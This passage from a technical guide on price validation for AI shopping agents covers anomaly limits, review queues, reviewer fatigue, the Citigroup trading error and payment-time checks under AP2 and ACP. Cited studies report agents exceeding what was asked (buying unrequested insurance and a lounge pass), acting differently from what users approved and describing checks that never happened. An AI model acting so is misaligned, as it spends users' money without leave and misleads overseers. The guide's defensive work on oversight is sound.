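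On sale days, the harness can check whether a shop has cut its other prices by a similar amount. Simply loosening the limits would help dishonest sellers, who could wait for Black Friday to advertise the monitor at €219. If a shop has cut most of its prices by about 20%, the Hidiroglou–Berthelot method will accept a 20% cut on another product but still flag a 60% cut. A new shop with one product has no other prices to compare, so the harness should keep the ordinary limit for that shop. The harness can also compare a price with the product's lowest prices in earlier sales, if the product is old enough to have been in one.

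Currency movements are easier to handle if the harness stores each price in the seller's own currency. Suppose a British shop keeps charging £190 before tax while the pound falls from €1.16 to €1.07. The user's price, including 19% import tax, falls from €262 to €242, but the stored price stays the same. The harness can check the exchange rate separately, with a tighter limit because one wrong rate affects every British offer.

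Even exchange rates sometimes move past a sensible limit without any error in the data. The Swiss franc rose by well over 10% against the euro on one day in January 2015, after Switzerland's central bank stopped holding it down. A harness that kept the previous day's rate would have made every offer priced in francs look too cheap. When a rate passes the limit, the harness should check a second, independent source and hold all offers in that currency until the two sources agree.

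## Human review of flagged values

Automatic checks can't settle every flagged value. If nothing confirms that Record B's new seller will honour the €219 price, someone has to decide whether to take the risk. The harness can put such cases in a review queue for an employee or the user. But reviewers have limited time, and recent measurements show that people often approve an agent's requests without examining them.

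### The route of a flagged value

The harness should queue a value for human review only after ruling out its own mistakes. Record A never reaches the queue, because rechecking the page corrects its price. The harness also rejects some values outright, such as an order total above the user's spending limit. The queue is for the remaining cases, such as a very low price that the page really shows, or two reliable sources that disagree about a model number.

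For Record B, the reviewer might see this:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Source page | A screenshot taken by the harness, with the €219 price marked |
| Comparable values | Six other shops, from €249 to €279 |
| History | A 30-day median of €259 and a 90-day low of €239 for the product; no earlier prices from this seller |
| Seller | Account opened three weeks ago, no completed sales |
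| Amount at stake | €224.90 including delivery, with no payment protection |
| If nobody answers by 18:00 | The agent buys the €249 offer |

The reviewer can approve the value, correct it, reject the offer or ask for more evidence. An employee can check what the page shows, but only the user can decide whether saving €24.10 is worth the risk of losing €224.90. Approval should cover one offer at one price. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that an agent may take a different action from the one the user approved, so the harness should store the seller, product, price and quantity with each approval.

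If a reviewer doesn't respond by the deadline, the agent should never treat the flagged value as approved. A shopping agent can instead move on to the next acceptable offer, and a reporting agent can leave the value out or mark it as unconfirmed.

The harness records each decision along with the rule that flagged the value. If reviewers approve nearly everything a rule flags, the rule's limit may be too tight. But an approval doesn't prove the value was right. Deliveries, refunds and complaints are better evidence, although they arrive later. If the harness loosened its limits after every run of approvals, careless reviewers would gradually disable the checks.

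### The arithmetic of rare errors

Suppose a harness reads 10,000 values a day, of which 50 are wrong. A check flags 90% of the wrong values and 2% of the correct ones. It sends 45 wrong values and 199 correct ones to review, so only 18% of the 244 flagged values are wrong. At three minutes each, they take about 12 hours to review, which is too much for one person in a day. A reviewer who approved all of them without looking would be right 82% of the time.

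The share of flagged values that are wrong is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of all values that are wrong, d is the share of wrong values that the check catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms helps reviewers much more than catching the last few errors:

| Check | Values to review | Share that are wrong | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 244 | 18% | 12.2 hours |
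| Catches every wrong value | 249 | 20% | 12.5 hours |
| Falsely flags 1% instead of 2% | about 145 | 31% | 7.2 hours |
| As above, followed by a second automatic check | about 80 | 50% | 4.0 hours |

The last row shows the result if the second check clears 80% of the true values in the queue and mistakenly clears 10% of the wrong ones. The check would save eight hours of work a day but let four or five more errors through.

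Reviewers also never see the five wrong values that the first check missed. A developer could have reviewers check a random sample of unflagged values, but a sample of 100 would have only a 5% chance of including at least one of the five.

### Selective editing

Statistical offices have a similar problem with survey returns. Many returns look odd, but correcting most of them would hardly change the published totals. In selective editing, staff review only the returns most likely to distort the result. *The editing of statistical data* (De Waal, Pannekoek and Scholtus, 2012) discusses selective editing as a way to make data editing faster and more efficient.

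Each return gets a score, and staff start with the highest. *Selective Editing Using Contamination Model* (2022) uses the standard structure:

score = suspicion × weight × |reported value − predicted value|

Suspicion measures how likely the value is to be wrong. The weight is the number of businesses that the surveyed business represents. Suppose a bakery with a weight of 50 reports a turnover of €30,000 when statisticians expected €20,000. With a suspicion of 0.5, its score is 0.5 × 50 × 10,000 = 250,000. Now suppose a manufacturer with a weight of 1 and a turnover of €2 million enters the full figure on a form that asks for thousands of euros, so the office records €2 billion. With a suspicion of 0.9, its score is about 1.8 billion. Statistics Netherlands calls this mistake a thousand-error and recommends focusing mainly on errors this influential.

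The 2022 study found that measuring suspicion on a continuous scale, rather than as a yes or no, made selective editing more efficient. A harness should therefore record the size of an anomaly, not just that a price failed a check.

Selective editing can greatly reduce the work of review. After statisticians redesigned the editing of a survey of Spanish industrial turnover and new orders, the share of returns that staff had to examine fell by an average of 20 percentage points, with no loss of data quality. Without a ranking, staff waste much of their effort. In the 1997 US Census of Agriculture, staff reviewed flagged records in the order clerks had typed them in, so they spent time on records that barely affected any county's figures and probably examined some important records too little.

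The score can come from machine learning instead of a fixed formula. Forteza and García-Uribe (2025), in *A Score Function to Prioritize Editing in Household Survey Data*, use this approach to rank cases in household finance surveys, where staff have traditionally reviewed cases one by one.

### Ranking an agent's purchases

For purchases, the equivalent score is the probability that a value is wrong multiplied by the loss if the agent acts on it. A company's queue might look like this:

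| Flagged value | Probability that it is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 monitors at €219 each from a new seller | 30% | €8,760 | €2,628 |
| A non-refundable €600 hotel room with conflicting dates | 20% | €600 | €120 |
| One monitor at €219 from a new seller | 30% | €219 | €66 |
| A €5 cable listed at €1 | 90% | €1 | €0.90 |
| A half-price laptop that is out of stock | 80% | none | 0 |

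The first case accounts for 93% of the expected loss, and the first two for 98%. The laptop's price is probably wrong, but the agent can't buy the laptop, so nobody needs to review the price. If a review costs €2 of an employee's time, the cable isn't worth reviewing either. The break-even score is €2 if reviewers catch every error and €4 if they catch half of them. The harness can skip any offer below that score.

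The harness should also add up the scores of all pending orders from the same seller, because one investigation of the seller can settle them all. If 150 customers each want one monitor from the new seller, each order scores only €66, but the total is almost €10,000.

In official statistics, a small error may disappear in a national total, but a person who pays for a monitor that never arrives still loses €219. A service that ranked flagged purchases only by amount might never review orders from people who buy cheap things. It could send those cases to the users themselves, or skip the doubtful offers by default.

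### The Citigroup trading error

A long list of warnings can fail even when the warnings are justified. On 2 May 2022, a trader at a London-based subsidiary of Citigroup meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created orders for 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), investigated, and each describes what happened next in its *Final Notice* (2024).

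The trading system displayed 711 warnings in a single pop-up that showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. According to the PRA, 65 of them were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation that showed a total of about $196 billion.

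The warning about the total value of the orders was at the bottom of the list, and it didn't show the total because a data feed was unavailable. The same fault had already misled the trader, who checked the size of the order in only one field. That field multiplied the number of units by the index price, which defaulted to −1 without the feed, so it showed −58 million. This looked like the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

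The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. By then the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm before the trader noticed. One was covering for absent colleagues and didn't escalate any of 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

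A hard block on the total value would have prevented the incident, according to the FCA. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had only a soft block on total value. London also had a hard block of $2 billion per stock, which was too high to stop most of the orders. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. Staff had raised its limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile, and didn't review it until after the error.

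In an earlier incident, in May 2018, monitoring staff worked through alerts in sequence because their system didn't sort them by size or urgency. They saw one half of a linked pair of orders too late, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

A review screen for a shopping agent should show the total first and group similar warnings together. If an exchange rate is missing, the screen should show the converted price as unavailable, because a default rate of 1 would turn £190 into a plausible but incorrect €190.

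### How often people approve without scrutiny

The largest measurements come from coding agents, because many of them ask the user before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they appear to examine a whole plan more closely than a single command.

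Anthropic also commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, replaced one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can't be the only cause of the approvals, since most testers approved the command even early on.

If reviewers caught 13.6% of the 45 wrong values in the daily queue, they would find about six, and 44 of the day's 50 errors would get through. Reviewers whose main job is to check prices would probably do better than the testers, who were busy with another task and weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to support replacing these requests with its own automatic check, so it benefits from a low figure.

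In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying $12 travel insurance and a $25 airport lounge pass.

One group had to approve or deny every action. They approved 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for, including the insurance in 12 of 34 cases and the lounge pass in 11. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each decision, compared with the three minutes assumed for a flagged price. Some may have wanted the extras. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would find helpful. The participants also weren't spending their own money.

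Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time. The comparison isn't strict, because people who chose "never" didn't see those requests. But it suggests that a rule requiring approval gives little protection by itself. With a fixed limit, such as no purchases from sellers without payment protection, the decision is made in advance. Participants in all the groups reported a high level of control, so users' confidence is a poor measure of how well review works.

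*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as growing trust, because it may instead reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the request showed a command without explaining its effect on the user's files. A shopping agent has the same fault if it asks "Submit order 8841?" instead of "Pay €224.90 to a seller with no completed sales?", which tells the user what the approval would do.

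*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial products often have to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automatic reviewer they have little or no control over.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and finds that sending more cases to a tired reviewer can reduce safety, although it didn't test human reviewers. For example, if reviewers catch 40% of the 45 errors in the full daily queue of 244 cases, they find 18. If a second automatic check cuts the queue to 80 cases with about 40 errors, and reviewers then catch 80% of those errors, they find about 32.

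### Flooding and delay

A dishonest seller can overwhelm reviewers by flooding the queue. At three minutes each, five hundred listings with slightly odd prices would take 25 hours to review. In the meantime, reviewers might rush through the listing the seller actually wants approved, or the harness might release cases to clear the backlog. The harness should group cases by seller, limit how much review time each seller can use, and keep unreviewed offers on hold. A seller with many new accounts can get around a per-account limit, so new accounts may need a shared limit, although this would make honest new shops wait longer.

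Waiting can also make the user miss a genuine offer. Suppose a shop offers the monitor for €199 and the next cheapest offer is €249. The shop has a 10% chance of not delivering, in which case the user loses the €199 and buys the €249 one. A review costs €2 and is always right, but a genuine offer has a 5% chance of selling out each hour.

| Choice | Expected cost to the user |
|---|---|
| Buy at once without review | €223.90 |
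| Wait 6 hours for a review | €217.92 |
| Wait 24 hours for a review | €237.86 |
| Skip the offer and pay €249 | €249.00 |

Here the review is worthwhile if it takes less than about ten hours. The limit would be shorter if reviewers made mistakes. The harness could rank urgent cases higher, but it should judge urgency by how quickly similar offers have sold out before, not by a deadline on the seller's page, because dishonest sellers use countdown timers to hurry buyers. If a shop allows free reservations, the agent can reserve the item while it waits for the review.

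### Evidence from outside the agent

Reviewers can't correct an agent's mistake if they see only the agent's account of what happened. An agent that has judged Record B's seller to be reliable will probably describe the seller that way, and its explanation may sound convincing. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that software practitioners often use logs and reasoning traces to work out what an agent has done. These records can help explain a decision, but they don't independently confirm a price. Choi and colleagues showed that an agent can even mistake outside content for a tool's response, so it may report a check that never happened.

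The harness should collect the evidence itself. It can take the screenshot, look up the seller's account and retrieve the price history, then show these before any explanation from the model. To check a price recorded from a page, the harness can also hide the recorded value and have the reviewer type in the price from the screenshot. Code then compares the two. This takes a few seconds longer than clicking "Approve", but a reviewer can't do it without looking at the screenshot.

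This method would expose a misread price, but not a false one. For Record B, the reviewer would type €219 and match the record.

### Hard stops and planted errors

Extreme cases shouldn't depend on a reviewer's attention. A user who never buys more than one monitor at a time could set hard limits of €500 per order and €1,000 per day. The approval screen should not let the user override them. Changing a limit should require a separate step in the settings, so that a hurried user can't do it during a purchase. After its trading error, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on total order value and cut the limit per stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

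*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes several ways to keep reviewers attentive, including deliberate friction, monitoring for low-quality approvals, rotating people between tasks and rewarding careful review instead of volume. For a price queue, the harness could send a case to a second reviewer if the first approved it without opening the screenshot. Paying reviewers by the number of cases closed would undermine the whole review process.

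Planted errors test whether human review works. The harness takes a true record, changes the price or product number, and puts it in the review queue with the real cases. Five planted errors a day add only 15 minutes of work. They should resemble real errors, since reviewers who catch a monitor wrongly priced at €24.90 may still miss one with the wrong model number. The harness must also ensure that approving a planted case can't place an order.

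A small number of tests gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from 58% to 92%. With 100 tests, which take 20 working days at five per day, the same 80% result would narrow the range to about 71–87%. The developer can then compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift, or on quiet and busy days. If the catch rate falls as the queue grows, reviewers should get fewer cases, and the harness should skip the lowest-ranked offers instead of approving them.

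## Checking again at payment, and running the controls together

The earlier checks test the prices an agent reads, but the user pays whatever total the merchant charges at checkout. Just before paying, the harness can get that total and compare it with the figure that led the agent to choose the offer. This takes only a few extra requests and can catch a change made after the other checks.

### Why the final total can differ

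A shop may raise its price or end a sale between the agent's first reading and the order. Delivery charges and tax may also appear only at checkout, because they often depend on the user's address, which the shop may not know until then. In an example from OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, changing from standard to express shipping raises the total for a $3.00 item from $4.30 to $8.30.

Some websites also show automated visitors a different price. Google's *How to fix*, a help page for merchants with mismatched prices, lists this as a common cause but doesn't report how often it happens. The difference may be innocent, for example if a shop chooses the currency from the visitor's location. The check at payment would catch a dishonest shop that showed agents €219 and charged €259 in the cart, but not one that charged agents €269 and people €249, because the agent's page and cart would show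 the same price. To find such shops, the harness could occasionally load the same product page in an ordinary browser and compare the prices.

Google makes a similar comparison for its shopping listings. Shops send their prices to Google Merchant Center, and Google's crawler compares each one with the price on the product page. If the two differ, Google may disapprove the product, then check it again over the next few hours or days. Another Google help page, also titled *How to fix*, covers shops that charge more at checkout than on their product pages, often because of handling fees or higher value-added tax (VAT) in the buyer's country. Google warns these shops or suspends their accounts.

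This gives shops a reason to keep their prices consistent, but it can't replace a check at the time of purchase. Google may have last visited the page hours or days earlier, and its crawler is an automated visitor that a shop could deceive. Record B's seller would also pass, because the listing, page and checkout would all show the same €219.

### The check step by step

The harness can make the comparison in four steps:

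1. When the agent chooses an offer, the harness stores the seller, product number, condition, quantity, currency and expected total, including delivery and tax.
2. It puts the item in the cart, enters the user's address and delivery choice, and requests the final total from the merchant.
3. Code compares the two records. The total must be within a set tolerance, and everything else must match exactly.
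4. If the records agree, the harness authorises a payment of no more than the total it has just checked. Otherwise, it stops the order and returns the corrected offer to the comparison.

Code should request the total directly from the merchant, because the model may describe the cart incorrectly. In *Agentic checkout*, a small developer project, the wallet replaces the agent's version of the cart with the merchant's, then checks the shop's domain, the type of goods, the price of each item and the total.

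Suppose the agent has chosen a monitor for €249 including delivery, and the next cheapest offer is €255. With a tolerance of 1%, or €2.49, the harness might respond like this:

| Final total | Reason for the difference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| €250.50 | Small price rise | Pay |
| €254.90 | Delivery costs €5.90 after all | Stop and compare again; the offer is still the cheapest by 10 cents |
| €268.90 | The cart includes a €19.90 warranty | Stop and remove the warranty |
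| €199.00 | The cart contains the version with a fixed stand | Stop and correct the product |

As the last case shows, the harness should also flag a total that is too low, because the cart may contain the wrong product or too few units.

A tolerance also lets sellers overcharge. A seller who knew about the 1% limit could add €2.49 to every order. If the harness has the tax and delivery cost, it needs to allow only a few cents for rounding. A wider tolerance makes sense only if some part of the total was an estimate.

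### Signed carts in the Agent Payments Protocol

A price can still change between the check and the payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, addresses this by linking each payment to one signed cart. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the process for a user who is present to approve the purchase:

1. The merchant signs the checkout, which contains the items and a full price breakdown.
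2. Software calculates a hash of the signed checkout. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the checkout, even by one cent.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the purchase to the user. The user's approval creates two signed authorisations, a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both are tied to the hash.
4. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment mandate and releases a credential for this purchase.
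5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current cart. Its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to that cart, and both return receipts.

Ordinary code must do all these checks, even if a merchant uses an AI agent for other tasks. *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which describes how a shopping protocol called the Universal Commerce Protocol uses AP2, also requires software to put the data into a standard format before hashing it. Otherwise, a harmless change such as a different order of fields could produce a different hash.

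If the user is away, the agent can sign the final mandates under conditions that the user approved in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two conditions for the cart, one listing permitted merchants and the other permitted items. Neither limits the price of an item. The merchant checks these conditions itself, so a dishonest merchant could ignore them. The payment companies separately check any limits on the payment. If a condition remains unresolved, the merchant or the company holding the payment details can ask the user to return and approve the purchase.

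Developers can define further conditions, such as requiring the total to be within 1% of the figure the agent used in its comparison. This would make the second check part of the user's authorisation, but the companies verifying the purchase would have to support the condition. Mao and colleagues reported that AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation in early 2026.

A signature shows who stated a price and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the price is fair or that the goods exist. Record B's seller can sign a cart for €224.90, the price the agent expects to pay, and then never send the monitor. The signed cart would still help the user prove what the seller promised.

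### Checkout sessions in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) was originally designed for purchases inside ChatGPT. Whenever the buyer changes the items, address or delivery method, the merchant returns the complete cart with an updated total. OpenAI's specification lists no merchant signature among the response headers. The harness should therefore keep a copy of each response, but the merchant could dispute that copy, so it is weaker evidence than a signed cart.

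The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP)'s *Checkout* lets the agent retrieve the current session to verify the price. This step is optional in payment company Adyen's version, so developers must remember to include it. The harness should request the checkout session rather than the earlier cart, because cart totals are only estimates until checkout, according to pkg.go.dev's *acpcart* (2026), the documentation for an ACP code library.

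*Delegate payment*, from the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), describes a single-use payment token that is limited to one merchant, one checkout session and a maximum amount, and that expires at a set time. If the harness sets the maximum to the total it has just checked, the merchant can't use the token to charge more.

### What a spending cap can catch

A spending cap limits the loss but usually doesn't detect the error. Suppose the user allows up to €270 for the monitor, and the agent chooses Record A because it misreads the price as €24.90. The shop charges €254.90 including delivery, so the payment goes through, and the user pays €5.90 more than the cheapest honest offer. A payment of €224.90 for Record B would also go through, and the user would lose all of it.

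The result changes if the harness sets the cap from the expected total instead of the user's budget. For Record A, a cap of €31, just above the expected €30.80, would block the charge and expose the misreading, but it still wouldn't stop Record B.

A minimum amount can catch some errors that a maximum allows. AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a maximum when the user sets an amount range but makes the minimum optional. If the agent put a €24.90 monitor arm in the cart instead of the monitor, a €150 minimum would block the payment, which a €270 maximum alone would allow.

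Developers also have to enter these limits in the right unit. The AP2 page requires whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who copied that style would enter €270 as 270.00, and a system that expected cents would refuse anything above €2.70. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a system that read 27000 cents as euros would set the cap at €27,000.

### Whether a wrong purchase can be undone

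Shoppers in the EU usually have 14 days to return goods bought online, but this right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for specific dates. It is also of little use if a fake shop has disappeared with the money.

Someone whose software agrees to a bad price may not be able to undo the deal under contract law. The best-known example is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). In April 2017, B2C2's trading program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. An error in Quoine's software had made the trades possible, and Quoine reversed them on its own. A majority of the court held Quoine liable for reversing them, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020).

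Quoine argued that the trades were void because of a mistake. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that this defence in Singapore's common law requires one party to be mistaken about a fundamental term and the other to actually know of the mistake. Since programs had made the contracts, the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place, and found that he hadn't known of the mistake. Asia Law Network adds that the court saw the mistake as being about how the platform worked, and that Quoine's programmer should have set limits to block such extreme rates. An anomaly bound would have blocked them.

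It is unclear how courts would apply this reasoning to AI agents. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so its programmer's knowledge was a reasonable guide to what it would do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the harder case of systems that are not deterministic. A language model may accept an offer its developer never anticipated. The trades were also between businesses, and consumer law may protect a household better.

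The same defence can work against a buyer. If an honest shop lists a €249 monitor at €24.90 by mistake, it may be able to cancel the sale by showing that the buyer knew about the mistake. A log showing that the harness marked the price as a probable error and then let the agent buy anyway might help the shop's case.

Card issuers have begun to offer separate protection. In April 2026, American Express announced cover for mistaken purchases by registered AI agents, as Fortune (2026) reported. But American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as something it will provide in the future, and the terms are narrow:

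- The user needs a US credit card that American Express issued, and the agent must be registered and use the company's developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express the user's authenticated instructions before the claim can qualify.
- The purchase must differ from those instructions, and the user must first try to return it where possible.
- American Express may reject a claim if the instructions were subjective, such as a request for the "best" product.

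An order for the wrong monitor could qualify if the instructions gave the exact model number. Record B probably wouldn't, because the agent bought the product the user requested at the price it expected. The user would instead have to dispute the payment for non-delivery. A wrong price may be hard to claim for if the user asked only for the cheapest offer, so the harness should also record a maximum total.

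An American Express executive told Digital Commerce 360 (2026) that the company would support both the cardholder and the merchant when only the agent was at fault. He also said such disputes were new and that the industry hadn't yet worked them out.

### The monitor purchase from start to finish

The table shows what each control would do on its own. It lists them roughly in order of the resources they need, assuming the agent has already collected the offers.

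| Control | Extra cost | Record A, misread as €24.90 | Record B, advertised at €219 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Almost none | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Limits based on past prices | Almost none if the harness has the history | Stops it | Only the 10% limit on change stops it |
| Comparison with other shops | A calculation on prices the agent has already fetched | Stops it | Lets it through |
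| Check of the source | One or two lookups per seller | Lets it through, because the shop is honest | Holds it until there is other evidence or payment protection |
| Check at payment | A few requests for the chosen offer | Stops it, because the cart shows €254.90 instead of €30.80 | Lets it through, because the cart shows the expected €224.90 |
| Human review | About three minutes | Stops it if the reviewer reads the page | Depends on the reviewer |

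When the harness runs the controls together, the limits based on past prices flag Record A first. The harness then reads the page again, corrects the price to €249 and adds the €5.90 delivery charge. The offer returns to the comparison at €254.90 and ranks behind another shop's offer of €249.

For Record B, the harness asks the user for approval unless the marketplace would hold the money until delivery. If nobody replies, it buys the €249 monitor. If the user approves Record B, the check at payment won't stop the order, because the price in the seller's cart matches the approved one.

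Applying the price limits early also saves time. If the harness caught Record A only at payment, it would have to repeat the comparison, and another good offer might have sold out in the meantime.

### How much several checks catch together

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of wrong values and flag 2% of true ones, and their errors are independent. All three would miss a given wrong value in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases, but at least one would flag a given true value in 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of cases. Among 10,000 values of which 50 are wrong, the three checks would miss fewer than one error on average but flag about 585 true values.

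The harness could instead hold a value only if at least two checks flag it. This greatly reduces false alarms but lets more errors through:

| Rule, assuming independent checks | Wrong values missed | True values flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 20% | 2% |
| Hold a value if any of three checks flags it | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Hold a value if at least two of three flag it | 10.4% | 0.12% |

The first flag can trigger a quick automatic recheck, and a person then reviews only the cases that remain doubtful. A strong flag, such as a price 90% below normal, should hold the offer even if the other checks pass it.

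The 0.8% figure is far too low if the checks share a source. For example, a price history, a shopping catalogue and a group of shops may all copy the same faulty feed. If all three checks depend entirely on that feed, they miss the same errors, and the combined miss rate stays at 20%.

Even a small overlap has a large effect. Suppose the shared feed causes 10% of the errors, and all three checks miss those. If each check misses 20% of errors overall, it misses about 11.1% of the rest. Together, the checks then miss 10% + 90% × 0.111³, or about 10.1% of all errors. This is almost 13 times the rate for independent checks.

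A developer can measure the overlap by planting errors and recording which checks miss each one. If two checks each miss 20% of 200 planted errors and their misses are independent, about eight errors should get past both. If 30 do, adding the second check has helped much less than expected. The planted errors should include faults in the shared feed, because changing one shop's price at a time wouldn't show whether a feed fault gets past both checks.

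A dishonest seller can also get past several checks at once by keeping a false price within the normal range and charging the same amount in the cart. In this case, checking the seller or holding payment until delivery is more useful than adding another price check.

### Matching the effort to the purchase

A check is worth more when an error would be expensive and difficult to reverse. Its expected value is

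p × d × amount × (1 − r)

where p is the chance that the purchase is based on a wrong value, d is the share of those errors that the check would catch, and r is the share of the loss that the user could recover. The table uses p = 2% and d = 80%, and assumes that an uncaught error puts the whole payment at risk.

| Purchase | Share the user can recover | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| €5 cable with easy returns | 90% | less than €0.01 |
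| €249 monitor, payment held until delivery | 90% | €0.40 |
| €249 monitor, paid by bank transfer | none | €3.98 |
| €600 non-refundable hotel room | none | €9.60 |
| 40 monitors at €219, paid by bank transfer | none | €140 |

A €2 human review is worth the money for the last three purchases but not for the cable or the protected monitor order. The harness should run schema validation, price limits and the check at payment on every purchase, since they cost almost nothing. It can reserve extra page fetches and identity checks for larger orders. For a flagged value, p should be higher than 2%, so a review may be worthwhile even for a protected purchase.

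A safer payment method can also reduce the expected loss more than another check. With no check, the expected loss on the monitor is €4.98 by bank transfer. A check that catches 80% of errors reduces this to about €1.00, while holding the payment until delivery reduces it to about €0.50. An agent that can choose between shops should therefore count payment protection as part of an offer's value, even if it adds a little to the price.
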